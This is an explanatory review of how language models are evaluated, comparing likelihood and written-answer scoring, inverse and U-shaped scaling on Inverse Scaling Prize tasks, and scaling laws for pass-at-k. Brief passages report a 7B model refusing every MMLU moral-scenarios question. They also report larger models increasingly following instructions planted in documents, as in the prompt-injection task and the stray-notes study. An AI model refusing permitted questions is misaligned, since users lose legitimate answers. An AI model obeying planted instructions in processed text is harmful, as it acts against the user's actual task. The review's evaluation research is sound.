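Both columns use the same task, so they compare the two scoring methods more strictly than either experiment in the 2026 study. From the smallest to the largest model, first-token accuracy rises by 19.0 points and written accuracy by 14.6. The likelihood score gives the steeper curve, the opposite of the result for statement ranking. Part of its rise comes from larger models more often starting their response with the answer letter, as first-token scoring requires.

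The errors don't all go in one direction. The 7-billion-parameter model refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero there, while its first-token probabilities still earned credit. Three model sizes from one family are enough to show that the choice of scoring method can change a scaling slope, but too few to estimate how much it usually does.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the prompt was varied. The two were about equally stable in the one model where they usually agreed.

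These models are now old, but the probability of a first token can be a poor guide to success in newer models too. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Google's Gemma4-31B to start its solutions to GSM8K maths problems with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn. In the base model, the share of correct solutions fell from 70% with the most probable token to 55% with the twentieth. Tuning made the model much more consistent in how it began, with a probability of 0.995 on the most probable token and about three in ten million on the twentieth, yet solutions starting with either token were correct about equally often.

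### Answers without a list

A fairer test of free generation withholds the answer options and lets the model respond in its own words. Until recently, these responses were hard to grade because correct answers vary so much in wording. Chandak and colleagues found that a recent language model can grade them reliably if it has the reference answer and only needs to check whether the response matches it.

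They then used free answers to check the older methods. They had the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 write solutions to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and graded the solutions with a rule-based checker. They compared these grades, question by question, with the same model's results under other methods. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

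| Method | Agreement with the checked free answers |
|---|---|
| A small language model matches the free answer to the reference | 0.97 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| The model chooses from the listed options in writing | 0.26 |
| Likelihood ranking of options that the prompt does not list | 0.07 |

Likelihood ranking therefore gave almost no information about which problems the model could solve. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because modern models get much of their ability from reasoning before they answer, while likelihood ranking scores only an immediate answer. The low agreement for written choices had a different cause, since most of the errors were problems the model got right when it could see the options but wrong when it couldn't.

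This experiment used one model, so it can't show trends with model size. Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models and found that their order changed when free answers replaced multiple choice on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. They first had to discard more than half the questions, because many made no sense without the options or had more than one right answer. Such questions are also a problem for statement ranking, which hides the other options from the model.

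*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) compared model sizes more directly, using a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The models answered 2,576 medical questions in writing, first with the options and then without them. Another model graded the answers written without options, and a human expert agreed with 49 of 50 sampled grades. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. The larger models' lead grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and it grew in all six pairs.

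The researchers conclude that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones. The gap does shrink in percentage points, but this may be because the large models had less room to improve. On average, seeing the options raised the smaller models' scores from about 44% to 77% and the larger models' from about 58% to 87%. This closed about 59% of the smaller models' distance to a perfect score and 70% of the larger models', so by that measure the larger models benefited more. The pairs also differ in more than size. For example, Meta's pair is Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Llama 4 Maverick.

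A small change in a test's rules can affect models of different sizes unequally. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests how well models choose the best explanation for some evidence. Letting them select more than one option lowered accuracy by 4 points for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, by no more than 7 points for the 4-billion-parameter version, and by 28 points for the 2-billion-parameter version, so the penalty did not grow steadily as models got smaller.

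Both of these experiments used only written answers, so the differences come from the task and not from likelihoods. The choice between likelihood scoring and generation matters more obviously for diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. In *Speculative Refinement* (2026), the number of refinement steps affected results on generative benchmarks but could not affect the likelihood score, which the researchers computed in a single pass.

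### Likelihood as a cheap substitute

Developers often want to know how a model's written answers are improving during training, but generating answers at every checkpoint is slow. Hangya and colleagues tested whether they could track this improvement using likelihoods instead. They used eight base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, saved at up to ten points in training, and four benchmarks that normally require free generation. The benchmarks were GSM8K, TriviaQA, the reading test SQuAD, and HumanEval in six programming languages.

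They made two versions of each benchmark that needed less compute. One used option ranking without listing the options in the prompt. They generated the wrong answers or took them from elsewhere in the dataset. The other version measured the log-likelihood of the correct answer. The table shows how well each version tracked the scores for written answers. "During training" is the correlation across one model's checkpoints, averaged over models. "Between models" is the correlation between the ranking of models by that version and their ranking by written answers.

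| Benchmark | Option ranking, during training | Option ranking, between models | Correct answer's log-likelihood, during training | Correct answer's log-likelihood, between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | 0.86 | 0.70 | −0.19 | −0.43 |

Option ranking predicted free-generation performance well on all four benchmarks and was, on average, more than 35 times faster than generation. The speedup ranged from about twofold on GSM8K to 130-fold on code. The log-likelihood of the correct answer predicted performance well only on GSM8K, where the scored text included a full worked solution.

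On TriviaQA, the log-likelihood of the correct answer fell during training while the written answers improved. Hangya and colleagues could not explain this. Schaeffer's team had found that the log-likelihood of the correct option followed training compute more closely than any score that took the wrong options into account. Evidently, a score can follow compute closely on one set of questions and still be a poor guide to written answers on another. Including the wrong options seems to help by cancelling changes that affect every answer alike, such as a shift in how the model tends to phrase replies.

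Two scores can correlate highly even when their curves have different shapes, because nearly any two scores that rise during training will correlate. On GSM8K, option ranking improved quickly at first and then slowed, while the scores for written answers stayed low for a long time and rose late. The correlation was still 0.71. Someone using option ranking to look for a sudden gain would have missed it. Scoring only the final number, without the reasoning, reproduced the late rise better.

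The model rankings are less certain than they look. Hangya and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for a rank correlation of 0.90, which fits a ranking of five models, not eight. With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means that one neighbouring pair changed places. The study also includes no models above 7 billion parameters and no instruction-tuned models, for which first-token and written answers have differed most. Within that range, it is good evidence that option ranking can track free generation even when the prompt does not list the options. Chandak and colleagues found near-zero agreement on MATH, but they compared individual questions, while Hangya and colleagues compared averages over whole benchmarks.

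### Benchmarks that mix the two methods

CompMath-MCQ, by Raimondi and colleagues, uses likelihood ranking for open models but has closed models write their choice from a list, so score differences between the two groups may partly reflect the method. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 90.9%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 with 90.6%. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Flash with 86.5%. The researchers conclude that closed models are still ahead but that specialised open models are catching up quickly.

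First place leads the best open model by 1.5 points. With 1,500 questions, the difference between two models scoring near 90% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the lead would be uncertain even if both models had been scored the same way. The change of method could easily shift scores by more than that. Closed models could compare the three options and rule some out, but they lost credit for any reply in the wrong format, which can't happen to a model scored by likelihood. It is unclear which effect is larger, or whether the same one is larger for every model.

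The problem is more serious for a scaling curve. The closed models are probably among the largest in the table, so the method changes at about the point where the models become much bigger. If listing the options raised a capable model's score by five points, the curve would bend upwards there even if ability had grown at a constant rate. If the closed models often failed to follow the answer format, progress would seem to level off instead.

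Raimondi and colleagues defend likelihood ranking because it needs no answer extraction and gives the same result every time. Those are good reasons to use it to compare open models with each other. To compare them with closed models, a tester can also give the open models the same prompt the closed models received and grade their written choices in the same way. This puts every model on one scale, and the difference between each open model's two scores shows how much the change of method affected the score at that model's size.

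## Tasks on which larger models first get worse and then better

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. Researchers had already seen this on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, before McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) reported in *Inverse Scaling* the results of a public contest to find more such tasks. Several of the winning tasks were later found to have U-shaped scaling curves, because even larger models did better again. Nearly all of this early evidence comes from likelihood scoring, and written answers may not show the same dip.

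### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 but no second or grand prize, mainly because they were not convinced that failure on the tasks would matter in the real world. Each task needed at least 300 examples. Entrants could test their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then ran them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the trend was not specific to one model family. Crowd workers also answered a sample from each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

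None of the eleven winning tasks required a model to generate text. Ten of them list the possible answers, and their official score was classification loss, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability of the correct option after normalising over the listed options. The published curves instead show accuracy, which is how often the model ranks the correct option highest. The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, has no list of answers, and its score is the loss on a fixed piece of text.

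The organisers also offered a score that can create a reversal by itself. It measures how much a change in the prompt shifts the log-odds between two words, which might reveal a bias. But if models improve with size under both prompts, but faster under one, the difference between the prompts grows with size and looks like a growing bias. The organisers asked anyone who used this score to run control experiments. No winner used it.

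In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winners, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt contains ten solved examples, in which every good bet happens to win and every bad bet happens to lose. The final question breaks this pattern. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, plays, and earns $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the correct answer is "N", but a model that has learned to judge bets by their results will prefer "Y". The tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters.

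Small models scored about 50% on this task, the same as guessing. Accuracy fell below that at about 10²² training operations and kept falling through three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve, because OpenAI had published so little about it.

### Adding a larger model

In the best-known retest, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Google's PaLM models on all eleven tasks, using the contest's prompts and option ranking. The largest PaLM used about five times as much training compute as any model in the original contest. The figures are percentages correct, except for Prompt Injection, where they are losses and lower is better.

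| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quote a new ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
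| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid deduction | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence, errors included | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the information that would help | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
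| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a pattern when told to | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | Ignore an instruction inside the text | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

Six tasks became U-shaped, four stayed inverse and one improved throughout. The prize organisers replied that the large PaLM models still did worse than the small ones on NeQA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction. The same is true of Modus Tollens, so the largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the largest model often does no better than the smallest, and that a U-shape does not mean a task is solved.

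The labels also involve some judgement. The loss on Prompt Injection peaked at 62 billion parameters and then fell, a partial recovery much like the one on Memo Trap, but only Memo Trap counts as U-shaped. NeQA has 300 questions, so the 3.7-point difference between the smallest and largest models could easily be chance, but the fall from 46.3% to 29.0% is too large to be.

Each U-shaped curve has only four models, so its initial decline depends heavily on the smallest. That model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens, while the other three were trained on 780 billion. On Modus Tollens, the correct answer to every question is "Yes", so a small model that always prefers "Yes" scores 100% without any logical reasoning. The drop to zero may mean only that this preference changed.

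The organisers also tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's accuracy fell, rose, and then fell again near the end of training.

### The distractor-task hypothesis

Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier "distractor task" whose answer is wrong for the real one. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distractor task, so they consistently choose the wrong answer. Large models can do the real task.

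NeQA shows how this could work. One question reads "A beagle is not a type of", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". Suppose a model understands the format and knows the relevant fact on a share *a* of questions, and guesses on the rest. On a share *b* of the questions where it knows the fact, it also takes account of the "not". Then

accuracy = ½ + *a*(*b* − ½)

A model with *a* = 0 scores 50%. If *a* rises to 0.6 while *b* reaches only 0.1, accuracy falls to 26%. At *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, it is 77%. Both skills improved throughout, and accuracy fell at first only because knowledge of beagles (*a*) improved earlier than attention to "not" (*b*). In this account, a U-shape can occur without an ability appearing suddenly or an all-or-nothing score.

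The shape of the curve depends on where it starts. Guessing gives 50% accuracy under option ranking, so accuracy has room to fall, but a small model that has to write its answer may start near zero. The same growth in *a* and *b* could then appear as a flat or rising line.

Wei and colleagues call the hypothesis speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues find it plausible for tasks like NeQA, and expect models to recover from misleading examples in a similar way. They are less sure about tasks that set an instruction against memorised text, since training keeps strengthening the memory too. They thought performance on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, would probably keep getting worse. In most of the model families they tested, performance on that task, measured by loss, had followed an inverted U. It first improved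 as models learned to copy text, then worsened as they began to follow the planted instruction.

A U-shaped average can also arise without a distractor. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues with many random seeds, average accuracy on a counting task fell and then rose as the networks became wider. But average accuracy among successful runs, those with at least 50% accuracy, rose steadily. The U shape came from the share of runs that succeeded, which fell and then recovered.

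### Separating scale, score and prompt

The dip appeared under option ranking, but changing only the prompt altered it. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example before each question, still ranking options by likelihood, all four inverse tasks became U-shaped or flat. The choice of example also affected scores. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest PaLM scored 24.4% with a randomly chosen example for each question and 0.2% with the same handwritten example for every question.

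McKenzie and colleagues gave models up to 72 examples and found better trends on most tasks, but every model they tested this way did worse on Sig Figs.

Wei and colleagues then simultaneously added step-by-step reasoning to the handwritten example, had the model write its own reasoning and answer, and graded the text after "So the answer is" by exact match. The fairest comparison is with option ranking after the same example without the reasoning.

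| Task | Method | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | Option ranking | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| NeQA | Written reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| Into the Unknown | Option ranking | 52.2 | 50.8 | 28.4 | 47.5 |
| Into the Unknown | Written reasoning | 47.4 | 54.6 | 60.4 | 83.4 |
| Redefine | Option ranking | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| Redefine | Written reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
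| Resisting Correction | Option ranking | 96.1 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Resisting Correction | Written reasoning | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Sig Figs | Option ranking | 40.2 | 34.3 | 31.1 | 72.8 |
| Sig Figs | Written reasoning | 31.6 | 37.2 | 14.2 | 32.5 |

On NeQA and Into the Unknown, the dip at 62 billion parameters disappears when the model generates its answer freely, but the model also had a worked example of reasoning and room to reason. No experiment separates these effects by having the model write an answer straight after the question, without reasoning. The answer on these two tasks is a single letter, and a large model that has just seen an example would probably write the same letter that option ranking picks. Most of the gain at 62 and 540 billion parameters therefore probably comes from the reasoning.

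The change in scoring method may matter more for small models. The initial decline with size disappeared because their scores fell sharply. Accuracy on Redefine now rises with size, but mainly because the smallest model lost 21.5 points, while the largest gained 6.1. On Resisting Correction, the smallest model fell from 96.1% to 0.8%. Wei and colleagues attribute such losses to small models' limited ability to reason in steps. Some of the loss could also come from failing to produce the set phrase and a matching answer, which isn't required when ranking options.

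Written reasoning generally helped, but on Sig Figs it lowered the largest model's score by 40 points. The curve for that task stayed U-shaped and ended at about the level where it began.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

The prize tasks were deliberately unusual, but Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for the same curve shapes in ordinary benchmarks. They tested 56 models on MMLU, whose average score stays flat up to about 3 × 10²² training operations and then climbs. They sorted its questions into ten equal groups by difficulty and plotted each group separately.

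Their score for each question is −(1 − *q*)², where *q* is again the correct option's choice-normalised probability. It runs from −1 to 0, and higher is better. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, it ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

As compute grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, fell, and then rose again. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising again. Wu and Lo also found versions of this pattern on five BIG-Bench tasks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian, but not on three tasks where average scores rise steadily from the start.

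Wu and Lo attribute the results on the hard questions to distractors. In their example, an MMLU question asks which way heat "doesn't flow". Small models gave the right option the lowest average probability, 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". But the models also gave 0.29 to another wrong option, so the example is weak evidence. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest deep double descent as a possible explanation but do not test it. In deep double descent, a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as the network grows.

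### Why accuracy hides the U-shape

In an appendix, Wu and Lo repeat the analysis using accuracy as the metric. The easiest questions still show an inverted U followed by a rise. The U-shape on the hardest questions mostly disappears, because accuracy drops to nearly zero and stays there. Two of their sample questions, answered by three Pythia models that differ only in size, show why. The question from the hardest group asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface (the answer is "none of these"). The question from the easiest group asks what people make from cacao seeds.

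| Model | Light: *q* | Light: score | Cacao: *q* | Cacao: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.11 | −0.79 | 0.37 | −0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.02 | −0.96 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.18 | −0.67 | 0.32 | −0.46 |

On the light question, the continuous score falls and then rises as model size increases, but accuracy is zero for all three models because the correct answer never ranks first.

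It is less clear that the recovery represents progress. Wu and Lo print the three models' probabilities for twelve questions, six easy and six hard. On every question, Pythia-1B spreads its probability more evenly than Pythia-160M and never gives an option more than 0.37. This looks like improvement on the hard questions, where the smaller model was confidently wrong, but like decline on the easy ones, where it was confidently right. Twelve hand-picked questions are not enough to settle the matter, but the same shift towards less extreme guesses had earlier improved the Brier score without any gain in knowledge.

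The definition of difficulty makes this more likely. Wu and Lo call a question hard if the models below the threshold scored badly on it, then plot those same models' scores. The groups may therefore reflect small models' tendencies as much as the questions themselves. The hardest group includes a sum about how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still get 80%, and the easiest includes a question about how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935.

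Selection of this kind can create opposite trends from noise. Suppose 30 small models guess at random on a four-option test. They will average about 39% on the tenth of questions they did best on, and about 12% on the tenth they did worst on. A larger model that also guesses, and whose answers weren't used to sort the questions, will score about 25% on both. Accuracy then appears to rise on the hard questions and fall on the easy ones, while the overall average does not change. If medium-sized models also share biases that the smallest ones lack, such as a tendency to choose option C, then sorting by the group's average would separate the curves most at medium sizes, producing a complete U and inverted U.

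The climb above 25% in larger models is real, and selection does not explain it. Selection also does not explain why the pattern was absent on the three other tasks, although small models can probably answer more of the questions there, so the sorting depends less on chance. A simple check would be to sort the questions using the results of half of the small models and plot the results of the other half.

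The declines on the arithmetic and Persian tasks also disappeared when Wu and Lo used the correct option's raw probability instead of normalising it over the listed options. On hard questions in those tasks, models gave all the listed options almost no probability, so the raw score stayed near its minimum of −1 whichever option they rated most likely. The normalised score could still fall, because it depends only on how the listed options compare. The raw score also tracked accuracy less closely than the normalised score did.

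### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecast, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich. It uses only models below the threshold and works as follows:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Fit a curve to the easy group's scores (a polynomial of degree five) and another to the hard group's (degree two).
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them, leaving out the medium group.
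4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the small models.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the later rise in performance, while a sigmoid fitted to the small models' accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did fairly well but missed the acceleration, which Slice-and-Sandwich predicted. The comparison is based on plotted curves.

The method succeeds partly because a degree-two curve that has fallen and begun to turn upward must keep rising, at an ever faster rate. Wu and Lo chose the degrees to suit the shapes they had seen, and report that higher ones, such as four for the hard group or seven for the easy group, forecast poorly. They also located the threshold by looking at where accuracy took off, which a real forecaster would not know. With a lower cutoff on MMLU, at about 2 × 10²² operations, the degree-five version failed. The method may still help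 reveal changes hidden by a flat average, but it cannot yet reliably predict when accuracy will rise.

It also has no counterpart for free generation. On a task of unscrambling words, Wu and Lo tried token edit distance, but it did not separate easy questions from hard ones. They also tried a score based on similarity of meaning. In every group of questions, this score rose, fell and then rose again with scale, but it was too loosely related to exact match to forecast it.

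### New reversals in written answers

Newer studies mostly grade what models write. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave nine of the prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. As the models reasoned for longer, scores mostly stayed flat or rose, and on Modus Tollens all three stayed above 98%. One exception was Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it. The experiment varied reasoning length, not model size, so it shows that these models can do most of the tasks but doesn't show how scores change as models get larger.

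Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems with greedy decoding. On 115 of them, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with 70 billion or more, by 28.4 points on average. Hakim picked these problems because small models did better on them, so the size of that gap means little. In a more informative follow-up, seven models answered the same problems with and without an instruction to be brief. The instruction raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points and cut their deficit from 44.2 points to 14.8. The large models overtook the small ones on the GSM8K and MMLU science problems.

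Both runs used free generation, so the prompt alone reversed the order of small and large models on those two sets. Hakim concludes that large models make errors because they write at length. Extraction rules also parse short answers more easily, which may account for some of the gain.

Reversals also occur in models that take images as well as text. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 such models from four families, using answers generated with greedy decoding and without reasoning. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, a smaller model beat a larger one from the same family on a category of questions by a net margin of at least five questions. In 87% of the family-and-category combinations with a reversal, performance both rose and fell as model size increased.

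Many of these cases could be chance. Only 133 pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, and up to about 520 of the 10,434 comparisons would pass if size made no difference. The largest differences are too big to dismiss as chance. On a visual jigsaw task, for example, Qwen3-VL 4B scored 84% and the 32B version scored 62%. But models in a family can also differ in training data and in how they process images, so size may not be the cause.

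Only one new reversal has been measured with both kinds of score, and it involves stray instructions. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate, edit or otherwise process documents containing leftover notes such as "Output as JSON", which the model should treat as part of the text. GPT-4o graded the answers, passing only those that did the task properly and ignored all three notes planted in the document. Among Qwen3 models answering without extended reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. This fits what the prize organisers expected for prompt injection, though these notes are leftovers rather than attacks.

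Su and colleagues then measured the perplexity of supplied correct and distracted answers in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the correct answers, and the largest Qwen3 wrote the distracted ones. The distracted answers had 2.24 times the perplexity of the correct ones in the smallest model and 1.30 times in the 32-billion-parameter model, so the likelihood trend went in the same direction as the trend in written answers. But the correct answers had lower perplexity at every size, so a test that only compared which set was more likely would have found no failure in any model. A model can assign a higher likelihood to a correct answer than to a distracted one and still write a distracted answer, because the many possible distracted answers can have more probability in total.

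The shrinking ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks. The distracted answers came from Qwen3 models, so larger models in that family may assign them higher likelihood simply because they share a style. The ratio would also shrink if larger models had a proportionally equal reduction in loss on both texts. When Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model to ignore stray notes, its pass rate rose from 54% to 66% on prompts that put the instruction and document in one message, but the ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51.

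## Predicting generated answers from likelihoods

Training a large model costs far more than testing a small one, so developers want to forecast how well the large model will answer questions before they build it. Likelihoods look like a good basis for a forecast because they improve measurably even in models too weak to answer any question correctly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tests this most directly. It compares three ways of predicting how often models solve maths problems in writing, including one based on the likelihood of known solutions.

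### Three laws for pass-at-k

The researchers used eight Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at up to eight checkpoints each, spanning about five orders of magnitude of compute. At temperature 1, the models generated many answers to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. Each law predicts −log(pass-at-*k*), where pass-at-*k* is the chance of at least one right answer in *k* attempts, averaged over the problems. It is 0 when a model solves every problem and grows as the success rate falls.

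| Predictor | Law for −log(pass-at-*k*) |
|---|---|
| Training compute, *C* | *E* + *A*/*C*^α |
| Parameters, *N*, and training tokens, *D* | *E* + *A*/*N*^β + *B*/*D*^γ |
| Average probability of the reference solutions, *G* | *E* + *A* × (−log *G*)^κ |

The reference solutions are the worked answers that come with the benchmark. *E* is the part that remains however good the predictor gets, and it sets a ceiling on the success rate. The researchers fitted all the constants separately for each law and each value of *k*. The first law follows OpenAI's practice with GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI used a power law to forecast the model's average log pass rate on HumanEval, although performance on some individual problems got worse with scale.

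Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the second law would reduce to the first, with 1/α = 1/β + 1/γ, if every model split its compute optimally between parameters and tokens. A poor split wastes compute. If β and γ are both 0.3, a model four times too large for its compute does only as well as a model with the optimal split and 57% of the compute. The Pythia models are far from the optimal split because all sizes trained on up to 300 billion tokens. By the end of training, the smallest had seen over 20,000 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. This imbalance helps explain why the second law fitted the checkpoints more closely than the first.

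### More attempts make a steeper curve

The choice of *k* changes the scaling trend. Suppose three models of increasing size have a 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt.

| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| Medium | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| Large | 1% | 63% | 100% |

All three columns cover the same models, but plotted as percentages, the first looks almost flat, the second rises steeply, and the third starts high and levels off. The three laws use −log(pass-at-*k*), which halves from the small model to the large one with a single attempt (9.2 to 4.6) but falls tenfold with 100 attempts (4.6 to 0.46).

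Schaeffer and colleagues found this steepening on GSM8K, where the compute exponent α rose from 0.121 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the removable part of −log(pass-at-*k*) by 24% with one attempt and by 58% with 10,000.

The plateau also disappeared, as *E* in the compute law fell from about 2 for a single attempt to practically 0 by 100 attempts. Problems that a model hardly ever solves lower the average when it gets one attempt, but with enough attempts, even a very low success rate per attempt is enough to solve them.

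An *E* of 2 would mean that no amount of compute could raise the success rate on one attempt above about 14%. In the second law, *E* is 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2%. A later base model, Gemma4-31B, solved about 70% of GSM8K problems, so neither figure can be a real limit on the benchmark. At best, they describe what more compute would achieve with Pythia's training data and methods.

On MATH, which is harder, there was still a plateau with 10,000 attempts, with an *E* of about 0.45 (a ceiling of 64%). But the exponent rose more than on GSM8K, to about 0.58. The researchers attribute this difference to models already being close to solving every GSM8K problem at least once, which left less for extra compute to improve.

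Krajewski and colleagues found a similar interaction in their own models on HumanEval. Their formula for the pass rate, *Q*, is

log(−log *Q*) = *a* + *b* log *C* + *c* log *k* + *d* (log *C*)(log *k*)

where the last term lets the number of attempts change the effect of compute. They fitted it to smaller models with up to 32 attempts, and its forecasts for the remaining cases were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. A claim about how free generation scales therefore needs to give the number of attempts, just as a claim about option ranking needs to give the length correction.

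### A stable law that forecasts no better

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well the laws forecast results by fitting them to models trained with less compute, then predicting the results of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model. They repeated the test with different limits on how much compute the models in the fit could have used.

On GSM8K, the constants in the first two laws stabilized only when the fit included models within about 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of the target's compute. The constants in the likelihood law were already close to their final values when the largest model in the fit had five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. Even so, all three laws predicted the target about equally well, with the likelihood law doing slightly better for small *k* and slightly worse for large *k*.

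On MATH, the likelihood law's exponent was stable over about two orders of magnitude, compared with three for the compute law's exponent. The paper's abstract calls the likelihood law "uniquely stable", which is true only for GSM8K.

One possible reason that stable constants did not produce better forecasts is that there was only one target model. If the 12-billion-parameter model lies off the trend, all three laws will miss it by a similar amount. The second law's fits did have comparatively large errors on the checkpoints that took the most compute to train.

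The errors are also hard to interpret because they are relative to −log(pass-at-*k*). For one or 100 attempts, the compute law's error levelled off at about 10%. If the true success rate is 2%, a 10% error puts the forecast between 1.4% and 3.0%. For 10,000 attempts the relative error was larger, but a large relative error can have little effect on the forecast when the true rate is high. If the true rate is 95%, doubling −log(pass-at-*k*) lowers the forecast only to 90%.

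A more basic limitation of the likelihood law as a forecast is that it needs the large model's *G* to calculate a success rate. A developer who has not yet trained that model must first predict *G* from compute, which adds a second source of error. The law is more obviously useful for a model that already exists, because computing *G* takes one pass per solution, while measuring pass-at-10,000 requires generating more than 10,000 answers per problem.

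It is also unclear why the law works, because a maths problem has a vast number of valid written solutions and the reference is only one of them. Schaeffer and colleagues raise this puzzle and ask whether the relationship holds on other benchmarks. Results from Hangya's team give some reason to doubt it, since the correct answer's log-likelihood tracked written scores on GSM8K but moved in the opposite direction on TriviaQA.

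The researchers' averaging method may be part of the answer. They describe *G* as an average log-likelihood, but their formula averages the probabilities themselves. If one solution has a log-likelihood of −50 and another −100, the second contributes practically nothing to that average. *G* would then depend on the few solutions that are shortest or easiest to predict. A weak model's success rate on one attempt also comes mostly from a few easy problems, so *G* and the success rate could well change together. With thousands of attempts, harder problems affect the success rate too, which might be why the likelihood law then did slightly worse.

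### Where two-step forecasts go wrong

The first step of the traditional two-step forecast, from compute to loss, can be very accurate. In *Universal scaling law*, a study from Meta, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) use the fact that loss curves from training runs of different sizes nearly match once they are rescaled. A law for the final loss therefore also gives the loss at every earlier point. They used models of 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters to forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.5% throughout training.

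They also applied the method to Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and predicted its final loss to within 0.3%. This extrapolates compute about 130-fold, although they used three early checkpoints of MAI-Base-2 itself and Microsoft's formula for the final loss. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* cites a forecast by Held that was off by 0.2% for a 25-billion-parameter model, which used 300 times the compute of the largest run used to make the forecast.

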